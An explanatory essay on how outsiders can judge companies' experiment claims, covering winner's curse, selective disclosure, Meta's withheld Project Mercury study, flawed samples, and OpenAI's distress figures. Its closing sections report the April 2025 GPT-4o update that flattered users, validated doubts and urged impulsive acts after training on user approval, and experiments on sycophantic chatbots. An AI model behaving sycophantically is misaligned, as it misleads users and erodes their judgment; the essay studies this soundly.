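Results that a company selects for being large tend to be overestimates, because luck helped make them large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose the shopping assistant really raises purchases from 10% to 11%. With 1,000 people in each group, the company needs an observed gain of about 2.7 percentage points to reach significance, so every significant gain will be at least 2.7 times the true effect. The significant gains will average about 3.3 points, so a company that announces only significant results will, on average, report more than three times the true effect.

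Marketing researchers Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that changing a website's buttons from square to rounded increased clicks by 55% in an A/B test of 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with roughly 2 to 3 million users each, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. They calculate that if the true effect were 2%, a statistically significant gain in a test as small as the original would overstate it by a factor of about 28 on average. The original website no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Buttons may matter more on some sites than on others, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The original study appeared in an academic journal, and journals also favor striking results.

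Li told investors that Meta's 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions was the largest gain from a single release on Reels, so it is a selected result. How much luck contributed depends on the size of the test. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Li chose it from 100 releases that all had the same true effect, and that sessions vary as much as the earlier example assumed. Luck would then add about 0.13 percentage points to the best result with 7 million people in each group, which is most of the reported gain, but only about 0.013 points with 700 million in each group. The winner's curse is almost harmless in a large enough test, which is one more reason to ask for the sample size.

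### How to shrink a reported gain

The most reliable remedy is for the company to test the best-performing version again on new people and report the second result whatever it is. A company can also split its data, using one half to choose the best version and the other half to measure its effect. This removes the bias but leaves fewer people for each step. In cross-fitting, the company then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates, which recovers some of the lost precision.

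*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares such corrections in simulations, including some based on data from an online testing platform. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the versions were nearly the same, but the uncorrected estimate did best when one version was far better than the other, because luck then had little influence on which version won. Corrections also tend to make estimates noisier, so a company that corrects for bias may find it harder to show that the winner beats the old version.

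An outsider can't split data that the company keeps private. But a reader who knows the estimate and its standard error can still shrink the estimate toward the size of effect that is normal for such features. If true effects average about zero, the formula is

shrunken estimate = reported estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of true effects across similar features. In the shopping test, the reported gain was 3 points and the standard error was 1.4. Suppose the true effects of the company's past features had a standard deviation of 1 point. The multiplier is 1 / (1 + 1.96), or about 0.34, and the gain shrinks to about 1 point. The "30% increase" becomes a 10% increase. If the test had been 100 times as large, the standard error would have been 0.14 and the gain would have shrunk only to 2.9 points.

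The formula also shrinks the estimated effect of the rare feature that really is a breakthrough. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, proposes a fix. Its method assumes a wider spread of true effects when the observed result is large, so it shrinks extreme results proportionally less. In the invented example, it would reduce a gain of 3 points to about 1.7 and a gain of 10 points to about 9.3, whereas the simpler formula would reduce the 10 points to 3.4.

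Mudd and colleagues checked the methods on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. They measured how far each estimate from the first experiment was from the result of the second. Simple shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with taking the first result at face value, and their own method reduced it by 21%. No method could have brought the error to zero, because the second results also contain chance error. The researchers were testing a method they had designed, though the improvement is in the direction that theory predicts. The study also shows that Meta's researchers know their winning tests overstate effects. When a company quotes a gain in public without saying whether it has corrected for this overstatement, readers should assume that it hasn't.

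To use the formula, an outsider has to guess how much true effects vary. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues collected figures that help. Across 250 experiments at Airbnb search, the average successful change raised bookings by 0.3%. In thousands of experiments at Microsoft's Bing, effects rarely exceeded 0.3%. Those were mostly small changes to mature products, and a new shopping assistant could plausibly have a much larger effect than a new button. A reader should therefore shrink the claimed effect of a new product less than that of a redesign, but a double-digit gain from either still needs a large sample and a repeat test.

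### What to infer from silence

The corrections so far apply to results that companies publish, but economists have also studied what people should conclude when a company publishes nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain this argument and test it with a simple game.

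In the game, a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. If receivers treated silence as an average number, 3, every sender with a 4 or 5 would reveal it. Silence would then imply a number from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 would reveal theirs too. Senders with a 2 would then do the same. Only senders with a 1 would have nothing to gain by revealing their number, so receivers would be right to guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent.

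The 324 people who played the game didn't behave that way. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. This helped them, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Players reached the predicted outcome only when they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Telling them near the end how often senders revealed each number did not have the same effect. People who read company announcements are in a worse position than the players, since they almost never learn what the company left out.

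When a company stays silent, even perfectly rational readers can't assume the worst, because it may have nothing to report. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and pass for one whose tests settled nothing. Suppose, for example, that half of all ad programs reduce users' trust, and companies publish only good results. If every company has tested its program, all the silent companies have programs that reduce trust. If only half have tested, a third of the silent companies have programs that don't. If 90% have tested, the share falls to 9%.

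When a company leaves out a number, the omission is stronger evidence that the number was unfavorable if the company almost certainly has it. OpenAI said publicly in March that users dismissed ads at "low" rates, so it must have measured the rate, and readers have some reason to suspect that the figure was less impressive than "low" suggests. They can infer much less from OpenAI's failure to mention an experiment that it may never have run.

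Companies have ordinary reasons to keep results private, since traffic figures can help competitors and user data can expose people's identities, but these reasons apply to some statistics more than others. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) run a project that helps companies test common website changes and publish the results. The agreement calls for publishing each test's effect, confidence interval, p-value, sample size and power, unless a company has a genuine confidentiality concern. The organizers argue that sample size reveals little about a site's traffic if the company doesn't also state how long the test ran or what share of visitors it included. But a company must approve each result before publication, so its unfavorable results could still go unpublished.

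### When outsiders don't know how many tests exist

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who can prove that each published result is real but can't prove that there are no others. A company that wants to be believed faces the same problem, and an auditor who checked only OpenAI's published ad metrics wouldn't solve it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a "naive belief" as what a reader would conclude if they assumed the sender had published everything. A careful reader's belief should differ from the naive one by an amount that depends on the number of hidden experiments.

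*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selection does surprisingly little damage when readers know how many results the company chose from, and can even help. Suppose a feature has the same true effect in 20 countries, and a company tests it separately in each but publishes only the best result. A reader who knows this can subtract 1.87 standard errors from the published result. The corrected estimate will typically be off by about half a standard error, compared with a full one for a country chosen at random, because the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution varies less than a single draw does.

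This depends on the distribution of the chance errors. If it is exponential, which has a longer upper tail, the highest of 20 draws varies more than a single draw, and selection makes the evidence worse. Averages over many users are approximately normal, so the benign case probably better describes a large A/B test. But that case requires every test to have measured the same effect. If a company picks the best of 20 different features, it is selecting partly on real differences between them, and subtracting 1.87 standard errors would usually be too much.

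The benefit also depends on knowing how many tests there were. A reader who doesn't know whether the company ran one test or 20 can't tell whether to subtract nothing or 1.87 standard errors, a difference larger than the typical error in a single test. The 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* finds that uncertainty about the number of draws (here, tests) tends to hurt the person judging the evidence, although a selected result can still be more useful than a random one. So just publishing the number of relevant tests would make a company's favorable results considerably more credible.

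Publishing more results is not a good substitute. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender does nearly as well as possible by exaggerating somewhat and choosing data that look like an honest sample supporting the exaggeration. A believable mix of strong and weak results therefore doesn't prove that a company is being candid. The paper also suggests that senders may collect too much data for the sake of persuasion when data are easy to collect, as they are for a company that records every click.

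### Project Mercury and other research kept back

Leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal what a company chose not to publish. Former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked documents that included internal research on Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point to a gap in Facebook's publications on fighting hate speech. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after one intervention, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper on an intervention that failed. They suspect that the company tried several and published one that seemed to work. They infer this from the lack of published failures, but the inference is reasonable given how long Facebook has dealt with hate speech.

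The best-documented case is Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happens when people stop using Facebook. The results became public through a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025), people who stayed off Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The plaintiffs say Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings.

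The filing describes the findings as causal evidence of harm, and some employees agreed. Firstpost quotes one who wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison." Another asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers that hid evidence about their products. According to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, the plaintiffs also say Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

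Meta's defense is that the study didn't work. Its spokesman Andy Stone said it was a pilot to test whether the study's design could overcome "expectation effects", in which people report feeling better because they expect to. According to LegalReader, Stone said that the design failed to do this and that this was why the study did not continue.

The objection has merit because people know when they have given up Facebook, and researchers can't give them a placebo. Someone who has read for years that social media is harmful may well report feeling better after a week without it. But short breaks can also understate harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that effects which build up over years are unlikely to disappear in a few weeks, and that a person who quits still lives among people who use the platform. The pilot's estimate of harm could therefore be too high or too low, and it is weak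 evidence about teenagers in particular unless they took part.

None of this explains why Meta didn't publish the pilot and describe its weaknesses. Stopping was scientifically sound if Meta had measured what participants expected and found that their expectations accounted for the improvement. But if Meta judged the design a failure because participants felt better, it stopped because of the result. Expectation effects would have pushed the results toward improvement, so a finding of no improvement would have been especially good news for Facebook, and Meta would have had a strong reason to publicize it.

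Documents released through lawsuits are a selected sample too. The school districts' lawyers quote the passages that help their case, just as Meta's press office would, and leaked studies probably attract attention because they are damaging. Project Mercury is good evidence that Meta withheld an unfavorable result. To judge how much Facebook affected the people in the study, outsiders would need the full report, including how Meta assigned people to stop using Facebook, how many took part, and what the participants expected to happen.

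## Finding out who was in the test

A test measures how a product affected the people who took part. A company that applies the result to its users in general assumes that everyone else would have reacted the same way, and readers can judge that assumption only if they know who was in the test.

The company first decides who is eligible. A test limited to US adults, like OpenAI's ad pilot, can't show how a product affects teenagers or people elsewhere. Subscribers have decided that a product is worth paying for, so a test on them may not show that a change would drive casual users away. Experience matters too, because a daily user will notice a change in a chatbot's tone that a newcomer wouldn't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers define whom a result should apply to, including whether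 those people are new to AI.

Analysts then remove some people from the data. Filtering out suspected bots is sensible, but it can also remove people who send a chatbot hundreds of messages a night, and a safety claim should cover those people above all.

The length of the test matters because people may try a new feature out of curiosity and then drop it, or tire of it slowly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large field experiment, argues that ordinary A/B tests mostly measure direct, short-term responses and miss later reactions by users and by the system itself. With AI products, the company may also update the model halfway through, in which case the result is an average over two different products. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the version for the whole study.

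Academic samples have gaps too. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed mostly recruited whoever the researchers could reach through partner organizations, through social media or by contacting people directly.

### Why millions of users don't solve the problem

A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If a company tests a feature on adults, adding ten million more adults gives it a more precise answer about adults but no information about children.

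Even in a huge test, dropouts can make a feature that drives users away appear to raise satisfaction. In an invented example, a company gives a new feature to 1 million people and withholds it from another million. At the start, 60% of each group are satisfied with the product. The feature doesn't change whether anyone is satisfied, but it annoys 50,000 of the dissatisfied people so much that they leave. Eight weeks later, the company surveys everyone who still uses the product. In the group with the feature, 600,000 of the remaining 950,000 are satisfied, or 63.2%, against 60% in the control group. The company can announce that the feature raised satisfaction by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 3.3. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but the conclusion is wrong. A reader could spot the fault if the company also published how many people left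 each group.

### Averages that hide small groups

Suppose that 70% of users trust a product, and that a new feature lowers trust by 10 points among 1% of users and has no effect on the rest (these numbers are invented too). Overall trust becomes

0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 60% = 69.9%,

a fall of 0.1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the company would need about 3.3 million people in each group. If it knew in advance which users were at risk and looked at them separately, it would need only about 350 of them in each group, which it could find among 35,000 ordinary users.

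Even a company that detected the fall could dismiss it, because a loss of 0.1 point would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point. But on a platform with 500 million users, the affected 1% would be 5 million people, and 500,000 of them would have stopped trusting the product. A gain of 0.1 point among everyone else would almost exactly cancel the loss in the average.

Companies can report separate results for the groups they have most reason to worry about, such as teenagers or very heavy users. They should name those groups before the test, to guard against selective reporting, and define heavy users by how much they used the app before it began. If a feature makes people use an app more, sorting them by their use during the test puts different kinds of people into the "heavy user" group in each version, and the comparison is no longer randomized.

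### Counting too many people, or too few

The measured effect also shrinks when most of the people counted never encountered the feature, as in the earlier example of an assistant that only 10% of shoppers opened. Analysts call this dilution. It is a serious problem for claims of no effect, because an effect one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many people to detect. A company that puts a feature where few people will find it can test it on a million users and truthfully report no significant change.

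*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in which Upworthy, a US media site, showed visitors previews of its articles with different headlines and images. The previews sometimes sat at the bottom of a page, where many visitors never scrolled, but Upworthy counted everyone who loaded the page. Its results therefore measure the effect of placing a headline on a page, which is smaller than the effect of reading it.

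The opposite mistake is to count only the people who engaged with the feature, as Amazon's 60% figure does. A company can reduce dilution without making this mistake if it can identify the same kind of person in both groups. Suppose an assistant appears whenever a shopper types a question into the search box. The company can compare shoppers who typed a question and got the assistant with control-group shoppers who typed a question and got ordinary results. This works as long as the assistant doesn't affect who types questions. If shoppers learn that it gives good answers and start asking more, the two sets of people are no longer alike.

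### When the groups don't stay separate

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, which is often false on a marketplace or a social network. Suppose a rental site raises its fee on half its listings, and each half would normally get 100 bookings. The half with the higher fee loses 10 bookings. Five of those guests give up, and the other five book a cheaper listing in the control group. The test shows 90 bookings against 105, a gap of 15. If the site raised the fee everywhere, the five guests who switched would have no cheaper listing to book. Assuming they would pay the higher fee, each half would lose only 5 bookings, so the test overstates the effect threefold.

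An experiment on Airbnb measured this kind of interference for a real fee increase. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* reports that at least 20% of the effect an ordinary test found came from interference. The researchers removed that part by assigning similar listings to the same group, so that fewer guests could switch between groups.

AI systems can also carry an effect from one group to the other. Recommendation systems learn from what people click, so if the old and new versions learn from the same data, each benefits from clicks on the other's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They examined a test in which some countries got a version that promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept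 the old version, users engaged more with the promoted items where their country's content overlapped more with that of the treated countries. This suggests the old version was learning from data generated by the new one, although Brennan and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, say the evidence isn't fully rigorous.

One remedy is to let each version learn only from its own users, though *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete separation is often infeasible. Separation also creates a new distortion, because each version has less data to learn from. Both may get worse, and one may decline more than the other.

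A small test can also miss effects that appear only when everyone has the product. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), a paper from the gaming platform Roblox, describes a redesign of the thumbnail images in a recommendation feed. A/B tests before each of the redesign's two launches found no significant effect, but later analyses found a gain. One proposed explanation is that creators changed their thumbnails to suit the new format only after its release. The paper gives no effect sizes for the redesign, and other changes after the launches may have caused the gain. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it weakens claims of no effect that are based on small pilots. If an AI system influences people partly by changing what creators produce, a test on 1% of users will barely detect that influence.

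### Ad tests that reach different people

Advertisers often use Meta's and Google's A/B testing tools to find out which message works better. These tools randomly assign the ad each user is eligible to see, but the platform's targeting software then aims each ad at the eligible users most likely to respond to it. As a result, each ad reaches a different mix of people, which is called divergent delivery.

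Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed this while helping the city of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads, which reached 96,150 people on Facebook and Instagram. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers, although they had set the same audience for both. The difference is modest, but gender was a trait they could check, and the software also uses much information about users that advertisers never see.

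Divergent delivery can even make the worse ad look better. Suppose that 10% of gardeners click on ad A and 9% click on ad B, while among other people the rates are 2% and 1%. Both types of people prefer A. If the software shows A to an audience that is 20% gardeners and B to one that is 80% gardeners, the overall rates are

A: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

B: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1% = 7.4%.

B appears to be about twice as persuasive because the software found it a more responsive audience.

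Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured the problem with data that only Meta has; advertisers can check only age and gender. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, most of them numbers that Meta's software uses to summarize a user's behavior. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

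Meta's other main tool, the Lift test, avoids the problem by comparing people who can be shown an ad with people who can't. The software selects ads for both groups in the same way, but replaces the tested ad just before the control group would see it. Across 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16% of the differences exceeded the threshold. A Lift test is therefore good evidence that an ad changed what its audience did. But as Braun and Schwartz point out, comparing the lift of two ads still mixes the effect of the message with that of the audience.

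Four of the five people who wrote the Meta study work for the company, one of them part-time. They argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser wants to know how each ad will perform once the software has targeted it. That is a good defense if the advertiser only has to choose which ad to run, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know, for example, whether AI-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones. The study also found settings that seem to remove most of the imbalance, such as identical budgets and audiences and a goal of reaching as many people as possible. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of these conditions, and a search of two more years of data found another 17. Unless a company describes its settings, readers should assume that the ads it compared reached different kinds of people.

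### Unequal groups and the Upworthy archive

If a company publishes the size of each group, readers can check for one sign of failed randomization. When a company assigns N people to two groups by a fair coin toss, the groups typically differ by about √N people, and chance almost never produces a gap more than four times that size. Analysts call such a gap a sample ratio mismatch. According to *How to Measure Your App* (2020), it can come from faulty assignment, lost data or processing errors, and it can mean that the people left in the groups are no longer a random selection.

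The paper that reported a 55% increase in clicks from rounded buttons also included a Google Ads study of rounded and sharp-angled ads. Kohavi and colleagues note that the rounded ads appeared 65,495 times and the sharp ones 83,331 times, despite a planned even split. The typical gap for that many appearances is 386, but the actual gap was 17,836. In their own replication on a Norwegian hardware site, the groups had 1,126,132 and 1,124,100 people, an unremarkable gap of about 2,000 when the typical gap is 1,500.

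A mismatch can also reveal a side effect of the product. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a test in which the groups differed in size by about 3% among everyone assigned and by about 5% among those who reached the tested feature. In one country the gap was about 11%, and the analysts found that the new version had slowed the site there. A test can still be unsound when its groups are equal in size, because they could lose the same number of people but different kinds of people.

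The Upworthy Research Archive shows how much outsiders can do with simple figures. Upworthy's successor company let Matias and colleagues publish the results of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, covering about 538 million assignments of visitors to headlines and images. For each version, the archive gives the number of people assigned and the number who clicked.

Before releasing the data from Upworthy's headline tests in 2021, the team interviewed Upworthy's engineers, read the code that assigned visitors and ran simulations, and found nothing wrong. Then an outside scholar noticed that the groups in some tests were too unequal (Matias, 2024). The likely cause was a cache, a service run by another company that stored copies of Upworthy's pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have saved a page with one headline and shown it to every visitor until the copy expired, then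 done the same with the next headline. People who saw different headlines would therefore have visited at different times. The team could not have found this by reading Upworthy's code, which was working properly.

In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024), Matias and colleagues advised researchers to treat 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, as not randomized. Seven research teams that had drawn causal conclusions from the archive repeated their work without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially. One team, for instance, still found that negative words in headlines attract clicks. These teams averaged over thousands of tests, but a company's public claim often rests on a single test, and the same fault could invalidate that claim.

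The archive contains nothing about individual visitors. This protects their privacy, which might reassure a company considering a similar release, but it also means nobody can use the archive to find out whether a headline affected older readers differently from younger ones.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures about one of the small groups that averages tend to hide. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), and the approximate headcounts in the table are based on that number.

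| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Of the two suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

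A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they are different people every week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following a fixed group of users over time, which would also show whether signs of distress tend to appear before or after heavy use of ChatGPT. The published figures aren't evidence that ChatGPT causes or relieves distress, because they include no comparison group.

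OpenAI finds these conversations with an automated classifier, and because they are rare, small errors can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose that 700 of every 1 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 80% of them (560 people) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (999 people). The estimated rate would be 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%, and nearly two-thirds of the people flagged would be false alarms. A more cautious classifier would miss more real cases and could make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off and said it has to tolerate some false positives, but it didn't publish the classifier's error rates. Outsiders would need those rates, measured on a random sample of conversations labeled by clinicians, to judge the estimates. The post does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time,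 but they were judging ChatGPT's answers, not whether users were in distress.

OpenAI also warned that later figures may not be comparable with these, because its methods will change. If a future estimate is lower, readers won't know whether fewer people were in distress or the classifier had become stricter. OpenAI could settle this by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations whenever the method changes and publishing both results, without releasing any conversations.

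The post's main claim was that an update had cut the rate of answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80% in real use. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Some of the old model's failures were probably due to chance, so it would do better on a second try even without the update.

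## Checking what was measured

Even when a company tests the right people, it can measure the wrong thing. Finding out whether an AI product helps people, misleads them or deserves their trust is slow and expensive, so companies rely on proxy metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for the outcome of interest. OpenAI counts how often people give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up, and Google calls a click high quality if the visitor doesn't quickly go back to the search results.

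A proxy works as long as it moves with the outcome, but a change to the product can raise one without the other. In an invented example, a chatbot gives useful answers to 60% of questions. Users approve of 80% of the useful answers and 20% of the useless ones, so they approve of 56% overall. An update then makes the chatbot more flattering. Only 55% of its answers are now useful, but users approve of half of the useless ones, and overall approval becomes

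0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 50% = 66.5%.

A large A/B test would measure this rise accurately, and the company would conclude that the update was an improvement.

Readers can check four things about a metric: whether the company chose it before seeing the results, whether it can rise while users become worse off, whether the effect lasts, and, if it is a rate, what the denominator is. Even a metric chosen beforehand can be a bad one. In April 2025 OpenAI relied on its usual metrics to approve a new version of ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days.

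### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, says the chatbot was also validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

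The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but testing changes separately can't show their combined effect.

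OpenAI then tested the new model on prepared questions without live users (offline evaluations). The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which recorded thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions in the A/B test. According to four employees, one called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

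This A/B test was a poor check on the training because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the test also measured approval. If people reward flattery, both the training and the test favor it. A more independent test would have measured whether the chatbot corrected users' mistakes or talked them out of bad plans.

OpenAI had one other kind of check. Its staff talk to each new model before release, and some felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which suggests a more specific warning. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the model because the user data looked good. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and said its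 A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

Neither account includes the results of the A/B test, so outsiders don't know how many people tried HH or how much more often people returned to it. Flattery may not have been its only attraction, because the update was also meant to improve ChatGPT's memory and give it fresher information. The people who complained after the release, whom the reporters call OpenAI's "most vocal users", may not have been typical. The average user may have gone on liking HH, in which case a bigger or longer test of the same metrics would have given the same wrong answer.

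OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of its release process and to block a launch over bad behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The first two promises are the most valuable, because they let evidence other than users' approval stop a release. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept them.

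The rollback also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to a March version called GG, which was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

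### Experiments on sycophantic chatbots

A controlled experiment can measure both how much people like a chatbot and how it affects their judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

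On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed them ended up about 1 point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about half a point higher and were 0.6 points more inclined to use it again. A company that measured only the ratings and the inclination to use it again would have concluded that the endorsing chatbot was better.

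The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the endorsement and how much from the other chatbot's disapproval. It also covered only one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues addressed both limitations in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and had those with a chatbot discuss personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

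After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one and found the conversation more helpful. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions over the three weeks (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The researchers had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory, so another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the small difference. People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to continue with.

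User ratings can also miss large differences in reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" to extremely sycophantic. On a factual test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, 81.9% of the objective version's final answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet in a study of 200 people, participants were about half a point more satisfied, out of 5, with the most sycophantic version than with the objective one.

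Those participants discussed questions such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, so they had little chance to catch the chatbot in a factual error. They may also have disliked the objective version's tone more than its independence, since the instructions changed both. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written. Naveed and Fain detected no difference in the quality of the final emails, so sycophancy seems to do less harm in some tasks than in others.

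*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the alarming view. In the study, 1,510 people each completed ten tasks from a set of 30, including dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic version of it.

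The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favoring the user's leaning. But it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by about a fifth, compared with no chat. It also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected such a chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version, with 77% of its considerations favoring the user's leaning, produced no detectable narrowing. People also rated it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again. In this experiment, users slightly preferred the better adviser.

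The different comparison groups help explain these results. People preferred endorsement to disapproval in Cheng and colleagues' study, and to neutrality in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Conlon and Schwardmann added sycophancy to a chatbot that already agreed with people a lot, and its ratings did not improve. Naveed and Fain likewise found that people rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the version without special instructions. People seem to want some validation but not an unlimited amount, so user ratings will probably mislead a company most when it is deciding whether to make an agreeable chatbot more candid.

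The comparison matters for political opinions too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, and people rated those chatbots more highly. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that experiment.

People also disagree about which outcome a chatbot should serve. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, found that some users valued its validation as emotional support in hard times. Others worried that constant validation encourages people to cut off friends and relatives. A company that claims its chatbot is "better for users" should therefore say which outcome it means.

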